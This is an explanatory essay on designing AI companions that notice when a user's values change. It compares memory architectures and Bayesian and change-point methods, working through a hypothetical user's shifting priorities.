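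Noise probably doesn't explain all of the jumps in ratings. When an event met the threshold, an average of 2.6 ratings had jumped, whereas independent noise of that kind would give about 2.2. So the jumps cluster somewhat, which could be because an event changed several preferences together or because some participants filled in a whole survey carelessly.

The released data may already show whether planned events cause large changes in preferences. Participants reported which plans they had cancelled or delayed, but Li and colleagues left those events out of the calculation. If preferences tied to cancelled plans jumped 15 per cent of the time, the events would explain very little of the 17.5 per cent rate, whereas a figure of 3 per cent would mean they explain most of it. Until someone reports that figure, a companion should treat 17.5 per cent as the rate of large changes *around* planned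 events, not as the effect of the events.

There are other reasons not to apply the figure to Ines. Participants picked the preferences they thought most likely to be affected, and two weeks is too short to show whether a change lasted. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. A planned new experience is also very different from a father falling ill.

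### Whether people can foresee their own changes

A companion could try to avoid the problem by asking. When Ines said at 30 that her career came first, the companion could have asked whether she expected that to still be true in ten years.

She would probably have leaned towards yes. Li and colleagues cite work by the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) on *projection bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. The bias could also affect Ines at 41. Exhausted after months of hospital visits, she might say she never wants to work another weekend, and mean it, but feel differently after a good holiday.

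In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described a related pattern they called the *end of history illusion*. People of all ages reported having changed more over the past ten years than they expected to change over the next ten. One objection is that this compares a memory with a forecast. If people exaggerate how much they used to differ, the gap could appear even when their forecasts are accurate.

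Researchers can avoid that objection by asking people for a forecast and later comparing it with what happened. Li and colleagues asked participants to predict their own ratings at every later survey. Projection bias implies that people should predict less change than actually occurs. Li and colleagues released the forecasts but don't report how accurate they were. Data from thirteen weeks would also be weak evidence about change over a decade.

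Values are stable enough that predicting no change is often a good forecast. But people whose values are about to change also tend to predict that they won't. So a companion can treat "this will always matter to me" as good evidence of how strongly someone feels now, but as much weaker evidence of how they will feel in ten years.

### Passing states and lasting traits

Ines may also sound like a different person from one day to the next without having changed. Psychologists call a lasting characteristic a *trait* and its expression at a particular moment a *state*. Someone can be formal at work and silly at dinner on the same day.

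Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much of the variation in what people write comes from differences between people and how much from differences between posts by the same person. They took three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 users, all from different forums, and had a language model fill in questionnaires on 26 psychological characteristics, including Schwartz's ten values, as if it were the author. They attribute 74 per cent of the variation to differences between posts by the same person and 26 per cent to differences between people.

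The 74 per cent in that split includes measurement error, and there seems to be a lot of it. Harry and colleagues scored every post by two methods, and for any single characteristic the two sets of scores hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.06. A companion's designer therefore can't use the split as a base rate and conclude that about three-quarters of what a user expresses is temporary.

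The 26 per cent is also close to what random numbers could produce. If every post were given a random score, the averages of three posts would still differ from user to user, with a third of the variance of the scores. Someone who mistook that for real differences between people would attribute 25 per cent of the total variance to them (one-third divided by one and one-third). Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates their estimate. Harry and Feng (2026) corrected for this in *Personas Are Not People*, and the share fell to about 1 per cent on the five main personality traits.

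Harry and Feng take the low figure as a sign of how much behaviour depends on context. It could equally mean that a language model can't learn much about someone's personality from one Reddit post. The second explanation fits better with the questionnaire studies, in which differences between people persist for years.

The basic distinction is still useful, and it is much better supported than these numbers. Harry and Feng describe a view in personality psychology on which a trait is a range of states around a stable level. On that view, one message is weak evidence of the level, but many messages from similar situations can show whether it has moved. The situations need to be similar because the topic affects the tone. Harry and colleagues found that posts in a personal finance forum scored higher on achievement and security. Similarly, almost anything Ines writes about her father's treatment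 will sound caring. To find out whether her ambition has faded, the companion would do better to compare how she writes about work now with how she wrote about it before her father fell ill.

### Why one updating speed is not enough

Suppose a companion keeps a numerical estimate of each thing Ines wants and moves it a fifth of the way towards whatever her latest message suggests. Five similar messages in one bad week would move an estimate two-thirds of the way to what they suggest. That might be fine for what she likes to eat, but it would be far too fast for how much she cares about achievement. If the companion moved each estimate only a hundredth of the way each time, a bad week would barely change its estimates of her values, but it would need 69 messages to get halfway to a new taste in food.

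Values probably do change more slowly than preferences, but the studies may exaggerate the difference. Researchers usually measure a value by averaging several questions, which smooths out noise, while Li and colleagues counted large jumps in single ratings. Some of their 52 preferences, such as making sacrifices to help others, are close to being values, and Li and colleagues don't report whether those jumped less often than tastes in food. A designer could check this in the released data before deciding how much faster the companion should update preferences than values.

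If the companion adjusted its suggestions faster than its estimates of Ines's values, it could respond to her refusals before deciding what they mean. It could stop suggesting Saturday meetings after the second or third refusal, while barely changing its estimate of how much her career matters to her.

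## How to store a life history so that change stays visible

A companion can compare Ines's old and new messages about work only if both are still stored and the model receives both when she asks about the promotion. Many memory designs lose one of the messages or fail to retrieve it. With some designs, the model receives both and still answers from the old one.

### Giving the model the whole record

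The simplest design keeps every conversation and includes them all with each question. This preserves Ines's sentence from age 30, her refusals and every mention of her father, in order. But eleven years of conversations may not fit in the model's input, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of memory designs, warns that performance can drop sharply as the text gets longer, even when it fits.

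A complete record also doesn't tell the model which statements still hold. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 invented cases in which a later event makes an earlier statement obsolete without contradicting it. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Chao and colleagues then checked three things:

- whether the model knows, when asked directly, that the old statement no longer holds;
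- whether it objects to a request that assumes the statement still holds, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day;
- whether it takes the change into account in an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week.

When given the history, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 55.2 per cent of these checks and GPT-5.4 passed 15.7 per cent. Both models have successors that may do better. In cases like the broken leg, where a change in one part of life affects another, Gemini recognised that a statement was outdated 69 per cent of the time when asked directly, but objected to a request that relied on it only 14 per cent of the time. Ines's case is of this kind. If she asked how to prepare for the move "since my career comes first", a model might well help her without questioning that premise.

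### Why a search about the promotion misses her father

The usual way to select passages from a long record is retrieval by similarity:

1. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It does the same with the user's question.
3. The system compares the lists and gives the assistant the few passages closest to the question.

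"Should I take the promotion abroad?" is close to "My career comes first", since both are about work, but not to a conversation about a father's hospital appointments. So the search tends to return the old statement and leave out the conversation, which is the best reason to doubt that statement.

*Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests for this problem. Each long conversation contains a remark that reveals someone's state, goal or value, and a later question depends on that remark but doesn't resemble it. In *Madeleine*, Shi (2026) ran two embedding models on the test. The models left the remark out of their top ten results for 33 to 43 per cent of the questions about goals and values, compared with 11 to 13 per cent of those about causes. Shi also cites results from another test, InMind, in which one of the models found a personal fact for 96.8 per cent of direct questions but only 5.6 per cent of indirect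 ones. *TriggerBench* (2026) explains why by showing that, in several of its categories, the earlier remark was about as similar to the later request as unrelated chatter was.

Shi's remedy is to train the search to connect things that go together in people's lives. A language model generated thousands of simulated lives, pairing earlier statements with later remarks for which the search should retrieve them. In Shi's example, a user who once said that learning to say no had reduced her stress later writes that she took on a project anyway and is exhausted. After training on such pairs, the search missed 20 per cent of the remarks about goals and 24 per cent of those about values.

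That would probably help Ines, because a sick parent is a common reason to turn down a job abroad. It would help less with someone who won't leave because of an allotment. Shi acknowledges that the simulated lives follow a language model's patterns for a typical life, so the search may be worse at learning associations specific to one person. A designer could reduce the risk by always including recent major events when someone asks about a major decision, even if those events bear little resemblance to the question.

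### Notes, summaries, graphs and decay

Other designs process the record before anyone asks a question. Mem0, which makes memory software for AI agents, used to do this in two passes. A language model first extracted facts from a conversation, then compared each one with the existing notes. According to the instructions for the second pass, reprinted in *ElasticMem* (2026), the model could add the fact, update an old note, delete one, or change nothing.

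Suppose Ines says one evening at 41 that family comes first. If the companion updated its memory by replacing the note about her career, it would lose the record of how she felt before, how long she had felt that way, and what had happened when she changed. It then couldn't restore the old note if she had only had a bad week.

Mem0 also reports that its own updates sometimes erased key information and that deletions removed things that mattered later. In April 2026, it switched to a single pass that only adds notes. Its score on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 92.5. The same release also changed how Mem0 searches its notes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping old ones.

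Summaries rewritten in the background, like ChatGPT's, can lose the same information less visibly. If the system builds each version from the last one, it can't recover a date or a reason that has dropped out.

A *dated knowledge graph* stores facts as links between people and things, with the period during which each link holds. When a fact goes out of date, Zep, a well-known example, closes the fact's period instead of deleting it. This works well for a change of address. For Ines, the graph might hold "puts career first, from age 30" and "father ill, from age 41". The first entry would stay open until something closed it, and nothing in the graph would connect the two entries.

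Some systems also let unused memories fade. Mem0, for example, ranks recently used memories higher in search results and idle ones lower, but deletes nothing. But how often a system uses a memory is a poor guide to whether it is still true. If Ines asks about work every week, her old sentence could keep coming up, and each use would raise its rank. Meanwhile, the one conversation in which she explained what her father's illness meant to her would sink. The survey calls this "functional forgetting", because a memory that ranks too low is effectively lost.

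### TransMem: storing the change itself

*TransMem* (2026) describes a system that keeps ordinary facts but gives changes entries of their own. Each *transition record* holds the old preference, the new one, the type of change, the reason for it and the date it took effect. The system builds these records in four steps:

1. It assigns each message to the most similar topic, or starts a new topic if none is close enough.
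2. It checks how many of the people, activities and other things in the message already appear under that topic. If fewer than a quarter do, the message may signal a change. The check applies only once a topic has at least 15 messages.
3. When five such messages have accumulated, a language model compares them with up to ten older facts and writes a record for each change it finds.
4. The system keeps a record only if both the old and the new preference resemble something already in its memory.

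To answer a question, it first retrieves facts similar to the question. It then follows any transitions attached to those facts, and any later transitions attached to those, as long as they stay relevant.

The main test was PersonaMem, which asks multiple-choice questions about simulated users whose preferences change. On its longer version, with 2,161 questions and histories averaging about 121,000 tokens, TransMem scored 64.7 per cent and the best competing memory system scored 61.6. The comparison with full text below is more revealing, and all its figures come from the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. The full-text figure for the latest preference is calculated from the overall score and the number of questions of each type.

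| Correct answers, per cent | Full text | TransMem, facts only | TransMem, with transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a preference changed | 89.2 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| How it changed over time | 77.7 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| What the latest preference is | about 61 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Recommendations that fit it | 52.6 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| All questions | 59.6 | 62.6 | 64.7 |

The full text of the conversations was far better for recovering how and why someone had changed, which is what transition records are meant to preserve. TransMem was better at identifying and using what the person wants now, but most of that advantage came from its plain facts. Its lead over rival systems may be a little inflated, because the researchers tuned some settings on 20 of PersonaMem's users. For a companion, this suggests answering everyday requests from short facts and returning to the original conversations when a question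 is about how the person has changed.

Ines would be a hard case for TransMem. Her refusals mention the same manager and projects as her earlier messages about work, so the second step could treat them as a continuation of those messages and never check them for a change. She also hasn't said what matters more to her now. When GPT-4o judged a sample of 200 transition records, it rejected only three, and in all three someone had given something up without replacing it. The judging instructions treated such records as invalid because they give too little guidance on what to recommend. Yet "Ines has stopped agreeing to weekend work" may be the most useful thing a companion could record about her at 41.

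Giving each record fields for the new preference and the reason for it also creates a risk, because a language model will tend to fill in both. "From career to family, because of her father's illness" would look like any other record, even though the illness is only one of several explanations that fit.

### HabitusMem: storing beliefs about the person

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) argues that memory should describe the user, not the conversation. Each entry in its system is a belief with four parts: a claim, the evidence for it, the situations in which it applies, and a status. The status is *active*, *superseded* if the person has since changed, or *retracted* if they asked the assistant to stop using it.

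The system rewrites these beliefs for each new question instead of storing them. A small language model called the writer reads the raw history along with the question and lists the beliefs that bear on it. A larger model then answers from the list without reading the history. Lu and colleagues trained the writer on four tasks: writing beliefs from a history, updating them as new conversations arrive, selecting those that matter for a question, and selecting those that matter for an action such as placing an order.

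They tested HabitusMem on 5,000 questions from PersonaMem-v2 and on VitaBench 2.0, in which an agent completes tasks such as ordering food for users with long histories. These are the results with Qwen3.5-397B as the answering model:

| Per cent | HabitusMem | Rewritten summary | Mem0 | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2, correct choices | 53.7 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| PersonaMem-v2, score for open answers | 32.6 | – | – | 22.7 |
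| VitaBench, succeeded at least once in four tries | 56.2 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 58.9 |
| VitaBench, succeeded all four times | 13.1 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |

Full text did best when the model could pick its answer from a list, perhaps because the options showed it what to look for. HabitusMem did better when the model had to write its own answer, as a companion would. The summary often gave the model enough information to complete a task once, but the model rarely succeeded every time.

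The four-part format contributed little. A version trained to write plain sentences scored 52.4 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, only 1.3 points lower. Accuracy fell much further, to about 40 per cent, when Lu and colleagues withheld the question from the writer.

Lu and colleagues also wrote 90 short cases to test whether the answering models followed the labels. Both models they tried were right nine times out of ten when a preference had been superseded. When a preference had been retracted, one model was right one time in ten and the other two times in ten. The writer had marked every retraction, so these errors came from the models not following the labels.

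A bigger problem for a lifelong companion is that the writer may get only part of the history. On PersonaMem-v2 it read only the first 32,000 characters. Under that rule, it would see plenty about Ines at 30 and nothing about her at 41. On VitaBench the writer also got the most recent conversations, which would include her refusals but might leave out the years between. Starting afresh each time does have an advantage, since no old belief can become a permanent part of the profile.

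### What each design would hold about Ines at 41

The entries below are inferences from how each design works. They are not output from the systems.

| Design | What it would hold | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Everything she wrote | The model answers from the old sentence anyway |
| Similarity search | Everything, but mostly returns passages about work | Her father never comes up |
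| Overwritten notes | "Career comes first", or a note that has replaced it | The companion can't tell that she changed |
| Rewritten summary | "Ambitious; has been protecting her weekends lately" | Her exact words and their date are gone |
| Dated graph | Career first, still open; father ill | Nothing connects the two |
| Decay | Everything, with often-used memories on top | The old sentence stays near the top |
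| TransMem | Perhaps no transition, or "from career to family" | It misses the change or guesses the reason |
| HabitusMem | Career first, said at 30; declines weekend work, from recent requests | The writer may not get the refusals |

### Overwriting or keeping everything

Overwriting has one advantage, which is that an old statement can't mislead anyone once it is gone. In systems that keep everything, old statements remain a problem. When Chao and colleagues directly asked LightMem, which kept old and new evidence side by side, whether an old statement still held, its search found the new evidence 77.5 per cent of the time but ranked it first only 5.2 per cent of the time. The old statement came first in 88.2 per cent of cases, no doubt partly because the question mentioned it. The imbalance could be worse for Ines, because she may have spoken of her ambitions a hundred times in eleven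 years and refused weekend work six times.

Even so, keeping old memories is the better choice, because a companion can later correct a bad ranking but can't restore a reason it has erased. Several designs also favor keeping them. *MemGuard* (2026) has its model add a new memory when in doubt about updating an old one, and *Memory-R2* (2026) allows deletion only of memories that are false, "not merely outdated". *Mem++* (2026) never deletes a document or changes its text, and only updates a separate mark showing whether the document is active or which later one replaced it.

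A separate mark also lets the companion record that a person's current priorities are unknown. CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, reviews related old memories whenever new evidence arrives. It can keep, retire or replace a memory, or mark the current state as unknown. The last option fits Ines because the companion would stop assuming that her career comes first without concluding that her family does.

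CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score on STALE from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, though it passed well under half of the checks that used ordinary requests. Every case in STALE also contains a real change, so the benchmark doesn't penalise a system that retires memories too readily. Such a system would be a problem for Ines, because most of her old statements will still be true.

Requests to forget need different treatment. If Ines asks the companion to forget something, it should delete the statement and anything derived from it, because the models in Lu and colleagues' cases rarely acted on a retraction.

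### What an entry needs

The following list is a synthesis of the designs above, not a published standard. For a change to be visible years later, each entry about what someone wants should include:

- **Date:** when the person said or did it, and when the companion recorded it if that was later.
- **Situation:** what was going on at the time, such as Ines's first big success or the months of her father's treatment.
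- **Source:** whether the person said it, did it, or the companion inferred it. "My career comes first" is something Ines said, the refusals are something she did, and "cares more about family now" would be an inference.
- **Reason given:** the person's own explanation, left blank if they gave none. Ines gave none for her refusals.
- **Confidence:** how sure the companion was and what else would have explained the evidence, so that it can reconsider when it learns more.

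## How to infer what the person cares about now

A companion has to infer Ines's values from what she writes and some of what she does. Statisticians call a quantity that can't be observed directly *hidden*. In Lu and colleagues' formal account of memory, a person is always in some hidden state, events can change that state, and each message is a clue to it. When a message arrives, the companion first allows for the chance that the state has changed since the last message, then weighs what the new one suggests.

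Lu and colleagues use this account only to guide their design, and HabitusMem doesn't compute any probabilities. Working through the numbers for Ines still shows how easily a companion could become overconfident.

### Three refusals

*Bayes' rule* gives the probability of an explanation once some evidence has come in. If P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, the rule for Ines is:

P(change | refusal) = P(refusal | change) × P(change) ÷ P(refusal)

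In words, a refusal is evidence that her priorities have changed only if she would be more likely to refuse after such a change than without one. The sums are easier with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × P(refusal | change) ÷ P(refusal | no change)

The companion needs a starting probability that her father's illness changed Ines's priorities. Nobody has measured one, so this example uses the 17.5 per cent that Li and colleagues found for large shifts in everyday preferences around planned events. Suppose that Ines would refuse 60 per cent of weekend requests if her priorities had changed and 20 per cent if they hadn't. Each refusal then triples the odds that they have changed.

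| Refusals so far | Odds of a change | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 2 | 1.91 | 66% |
| 3 | 5.73 | 85% |

The result depends a lot on the assumptions. If the companion started at 5 per cent, three refusals would raise its estimate only to 59 per cent. If it started at 17.5 per cent but refusals were only twice as likely after a change as without one, its estimate would reach 63 per cent.

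The companion also has to count the weekends Ines agrees to work. On the same assumptions, she would agree 40 per cent of the time after a change and 80 per cent otherwise, so each time she agrees, the odds of a change halve. But Ines only asks for help wording her refusals. If she also agreed to work three other weekends without mentioning it, the probability of a change would be 42 per cent, but the companion would still estimate it at 85 per cent.

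### When the refusals share a cause

Multiplying by three for each refusal treats the refusals as independent evidence, which they may not be. If Ines is going through a few hard weeks, that could explain all three refusals, and the second and third would add little to the first.

Suppose that if her priorities haven't changed, there is a one in five chance that she is in a hard stretch. She refuses 60 per cent of requests during a hard stretch or after a lasting change, and 10 per cent otherwise. Her average refusal rate without a lasting change is still 20 per cent, so the first refusal is as strong evidence of a change as it was before, but later refusals in the same stretch are weaker evidence.

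| Refusals in the same few weeks | Probability of a change, if separate | Probability, allowing for a hard stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 66% | 49% |
| 3 | 85% | 51% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 51% |

After three refusals, the companion has all but ruled out the possibility that these are just ordinary weeks. It learns nothing more from the next seven, because refusals don't show whether she is in a hard stretch or has changed for good.

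A refusal some months later would be much stronger evidence. If the companion knew that the hard stretch had ended, one more refusal would raise the probability from 51 to 86 per cent, and one agreement would lower it to 32. A designer could therefore have the companion treat a cluster of refusals as roughly one piece of evidence and look for more evidence from a different time.

Clusters like this appear in real data. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) studied over 100 million film ratings by Netflix customers and found that the ratings a customer gave on a single day tended to bunch around one value. Koren suggests this could be due to the customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account.

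### Whether language models update this way

The language model inside the companion may not do all this well by itself. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then learned which one the traveller preferred. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 per cent, and some smaller models didn't improve at all. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models without Bayesian training often use shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

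Training helped considerably. After learning to imitate the Bayesian program, a small model, Gemma 2 9B, reached 76 per cent after five rounds. It reached only 61 per cent when trained on the correct answers instead, perhaps because it learned to stay unsure by imitating the program's early mistakes. These models are old now. The task was also easier than following Ines, because the travellers' preferences never changed.

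More recently, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models still generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs within a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates drifted further from the rule as repeated games went on, which is a bad sign for an assistant meant to last decades.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify a problem that applies directly to profiles. They distinguish what a belief predicts from its *weight*, meaning how much new evidence it takes to change the belief. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give the next toss a 50 per cent chance of heads. If it comes up heads, the first person should raise their estimate for the following toss to 60 per cent, and the second to only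 about 51.

Nine models treated a list of 64 coin tosses as if it were 20 to 53 tosses' worth of evidence. They gave a summary of the same tosses the weight of anywhere from 9 to 151, and the largest models did no better than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave either version the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. A profile entry such as "Ines tends to decline weekend work" is therefore a poor basis for updating an estimate of what she cares about. "Declined 6 of 8 requests between March and May" is better, as long as the model works from the numbers when it answers.

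A designer can also have a separate program do the arithmetic instead of the language model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a program that applies Bayes' rule and gives the model the resulting probabilities. Someone still has to specify how much more likely a refusal is after a change in values, and in Ines's case that number is a guess.

A good estimate of what the person cares about now doesn't help if the model ignores it when it writes. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated conversations in which a user's preference was settled, had become uncertain or had been revised. The models picked a suitable reply from a set of options over 80 per cent of the time in all three situations. When they wrote their own replies, they simply acted on the old preference in 59 per cent of the uncertain cases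 and 52 per cent of the revised ones.

### Following a gradual drift

So far the question has been whether Ines changed at all. Values can also drift, and then the companion needs a running estimate. The simplest method is a *moving average*:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

Here M is the companion's estimate, V is how much the person really cares about something, and t counts the updates. λ (lambda) sets how fast the companion learns. When λ is 0.1, each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards V. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses this rule for the assistants in its simulated society. In that simulation, the assistant's estimate also influences the person, an effect left out here.

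If V rises by a steady amount v at each step, the estimate lags behind it. After each update, the gap is (1 − λ) times the old gap, plus v. The gap levels off at v/λ, so a companion that learns half as fast ends up twice as far behind.

Learning faster also adds error to the estimate, because the companion observes V plus noise, such as a bad day or an ambiguous message. If the noise has standard deviation σ (sigma) and is independent from one observation to the next, each observation adds λ²σ² to the variance of the estimate, and that contribution is multiplied by (1 − λ)² at every later step. The contributions add up to λσ²/(2 − λ).

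The average squared error is the square of the lag plus this variance. For a drift of 0.02 per step and noise of 0.3, in arbitrary units, it comes to:

| Learning speed λ | Squared lag | Variance from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

The slow companion makes most of its errors by being out of date, and the fast one by overreacting. The best speed here is about 0.24, with an error of 0.019, so a speed of 0.3 performs almost as well as this method can.

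Much of the work on changing preferences uses variants of the same idea. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone is trying to achieve, their *reward function*, from what they do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps its updates the same size, instead of shrinking them over time as a standard method would, so that it can keep tracking a changing reward. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) trains language models on people's past choices between answers and gives older choices exponentially less influence.

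Language models may discount old evidence without being designed to. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave small models 100 random outcomes, such as rolls of a loaded die whose favoured face changed halfway through. A version of Bayes' rule that gradually discounts old evidence fitted the models' predictions better than one that weights all evidence equally. If larger models do the same, a companion that reads Ines's whole history may be discounting her older statements at a rate nobody chose.

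### Why forgetting the past can backfire

When Koren discounted older Netflix ratings to keep up with customers' changing tastes, the predictions got worse. Across a range of decay rates, accuracy improved as the decay got weaker and was best with none. Customers still liked much of what they used to like, and each had rated too few films for the system to discard any ratings.

Koren instead kept all the ratings and split each customer's behaviour into a part that stays fixed, a part that drifts slowly, and a part that applies to a single day. A simple version of the model uses only how generously each customer rates and how highly customers in general rate each film. Adding a slow drift in the customer's generosity cut its typical error from 0.977 stars to 0.973, and adding the single-day part cut it to 0.961. The single-day part helps because it accounts for passing moods that would otherwise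 distort the estimate of the customer's lasting habits.

How useful a person's distant past is seems to depend on the subject matter. *WASP* (2026) tested how well a model could predict a person's later responses from different parts of their history. The latest part worked best in both datasets, Amazon23 and AbsGen. Compared with using a stranger's history, the oldest part helped about half as much as the latest part in Amazon23, but less than a tenth as much in AbsGen.

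Updating preferences and values at the same speed makes the moving average less accurate. The preference in the table above drifts by 0.02 per step, and its best update speed is 0.24. For a value that drifts a tenth as fast with the same noise, the best speed is about 0.055. If the companion used 0.055 for both, its error on the preference would be seven times the minimum. If it used 0.24 for both, its error on the value would be about three times the minimum. Nobody has measured the drift and noise for a real user's values, so a designer would have to estimate them from the record. An even faster layer, like Koren's single-day part, could account for Ines's bad weeks.

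### Sudden changes

A moving average adjusts slowly to sudden changes. If Ines's priorities shifted in the week of her father's diagnosis, a companion with λ at 0.1 would need 22 observations to close 90% of the gap between its estimate and her new priorities. Raising λ would speed this up but make the estimate noisier in years when her priorities are stable.

*Change-point* methods avoid this by asking when the last change happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, divide the data into runs, within which the underlying pattern stays the same. Their method keeps a probability for every possible length of the current run, and updates it with each new observation:

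1. For each possible run length, it predicts the observation using only the data since that run began.
2. It shifts probability towards the run lengths that predicted well.
3. It allows for a set chance, the *hazard rate*, that the old run has just ended and a new one has begun.

Suppose Ines agreed to 20 weekend requests in a row and then refused three. The companion expects her habits to change about once in every hundred requests, and it treats every refusal rate as equally likely at the outset and after each change. After one refusal, the odds that her habits changed at the first refusal, rather than not at all, are about 1 to 9. After two they are a little below even, and after three they are about 5 to 1. If her habits haven't changed, the companion would then expect a 16 per cent chance that she refuses the next request. If they have, it would expect an 80 per cent chance. A moving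 average with λ at 0.1 that started from zero would have risen to 27 per cent.

This method ignores old data only once new data indicate a change, which suits someone whose values stay the same for years. But Adams and MacKay assume that the pattern after a change is unrelated to the pattern before it. That assumption is too strong for Ines, since people who change usually change only a little. A companion could start the new run from its old estimate but give it more uncertainty.

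The companion should be able to conclude that a person's values haven't changed. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) estimates when each person answering 20 questions suddenly speeds up, and the probability that they never do. It classified 217 of 256 people as never speeding up.

A change-point method would flag a hard stretch as readily as a lasting change, because both can begin abruptly. *Hidden Markov models* can do better because they allow a person to return to an earlier state. The designer defines a few hidden states, such as ordinary weeks, a hard stretch and changed priorities, and gives each one a refusal rate and a probability of moving to each of the others. If a hard stretch has a 10 per cent chance of ending each week, only about 6 per cent of them last beyond 26 weeks. Half a year of refusals would then suggest changed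 priorities, even though Ines refuses at the same rate in both states. But a parent's illness can last for years, and the model could misclassify a hard stretch that long as changed priorities.

In the standard version, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the person has been in it. That is unrealistic for exhaustion, which builds up. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed probabilities with a small neural network that uses the whole history. In a test on thirty mice exploring a maze, the model found three goals without any labels: getting water, going home and exploring. It also predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier method that uses a short, fixed stretch of history.

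These goals change within hours. A mouse that drinks and then heads home hasn't changed what it values, and Ines hasn't either if she works all week and visits her father on Saturday. A designer would have to make sure the model's states last for months or years before applying it to values.

A companion can also follow a change by retraining its model on the person's reactions. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model trained this way learned a style, then dropped it when its simulated user no longer wanted it. The model adapted quickly, but a companion that stored preferences only in its model's weights would have no record of the old preference to compare with the new one.

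### New values or new circumstances

Even if the companion has done all this well and is nearly certain that Ines's refusals have a lasting cause, it may be wrong to conclude that her values have changed. She may want the career as much as ever but have no one to care for her father.

More refusals won't help the companion choose between the two explanations. If she would refuse 60 per cent of weekend requests under either one, each refusal leaves the odds between them unchanged. If each began with a probability of 17.5 per cent, a thousand refusals would raise both to 50 per cent by ruling out the other explanations. *Belief-State Engine* gives the general result that Bayes' rule can't separate explanations that predict the same observations. Any preference the companion has between these two comes from its starting assumptions, which might be no more than a stereotype about daughters.

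A change in beliefs can also look like a change in values. Ines may have learned that her father has a year to live, decided that the carer neglects him, or concluded that her firm is about to fail and the promotion is worth little. Any of these could make her refuse the promotion without changing how much she cares about her father or her career. She could also be mistaken, in which case better information might help her more than advice about priorities.

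Inferring goals from behaviour is inherently difficult because many different goals, or reward functions, can explain the same actions. Sheng and colleagues cite a proof from 2000 that this makes inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the problem gets worse if goals can change over time, because the ambiguity can then arise at every step. Its method looks for the explanation with the fewest changes of goal. If Ines began to act differently, the method would tend to attribute this to new circumstances rather than new values. This is a sensible default because values tend to be stable, but it is an assumption, and it will be wrong for people whose values have changed.

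Behaviour can change even when goals and circumstances stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) studies agents that act differently over time because they are still learning how to reach a fixed goal. Ines might start refusing Saturdays once she learns how long a hospital visit takes.

A change in one that leaves the other alone would separate the two explanations. Suppose Ines's brother starts looking after their father at weekends. If only the lack of care was holding her back, she should return to refusing about 10 per cent of requests. If her values have changed, she might still refuse 60 per cent. One refusal would then multiply the odds that her values have changed by six, and one agreement would divide them by a little over two.

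The companion can't arrange for the brother to help, but the record may include a similar situation. Perhaps he visited for a month in the spring, and the record shows whether Ines went back to working weekends. A longer record is more likely to include such a month, but a companion that only counts refusals would miss it. Her own words could also be evidence. If she said "I'd go tomorrow if someone could look after Dad," that would tell the companion more on this point than many polite refusals.

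The companion also needs a way to record the answer. Lu and colleagues' hidden state combines lasting dispositions, current circumstances and explicit constraints. That is fine for ordering dinner, where it makes little difference whether someone avoids spicy food out of taste or on a doctor's orders. For the promotion, the companion should keep separate estimates of how much Ines cares about her career and how free she is to pursue it. If she lacks only a carer, the companion could help her look for one, but if she no longer wants the job, that help would make it easier for her to take it anyway.

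## How to test whether an assistant has noticed a change

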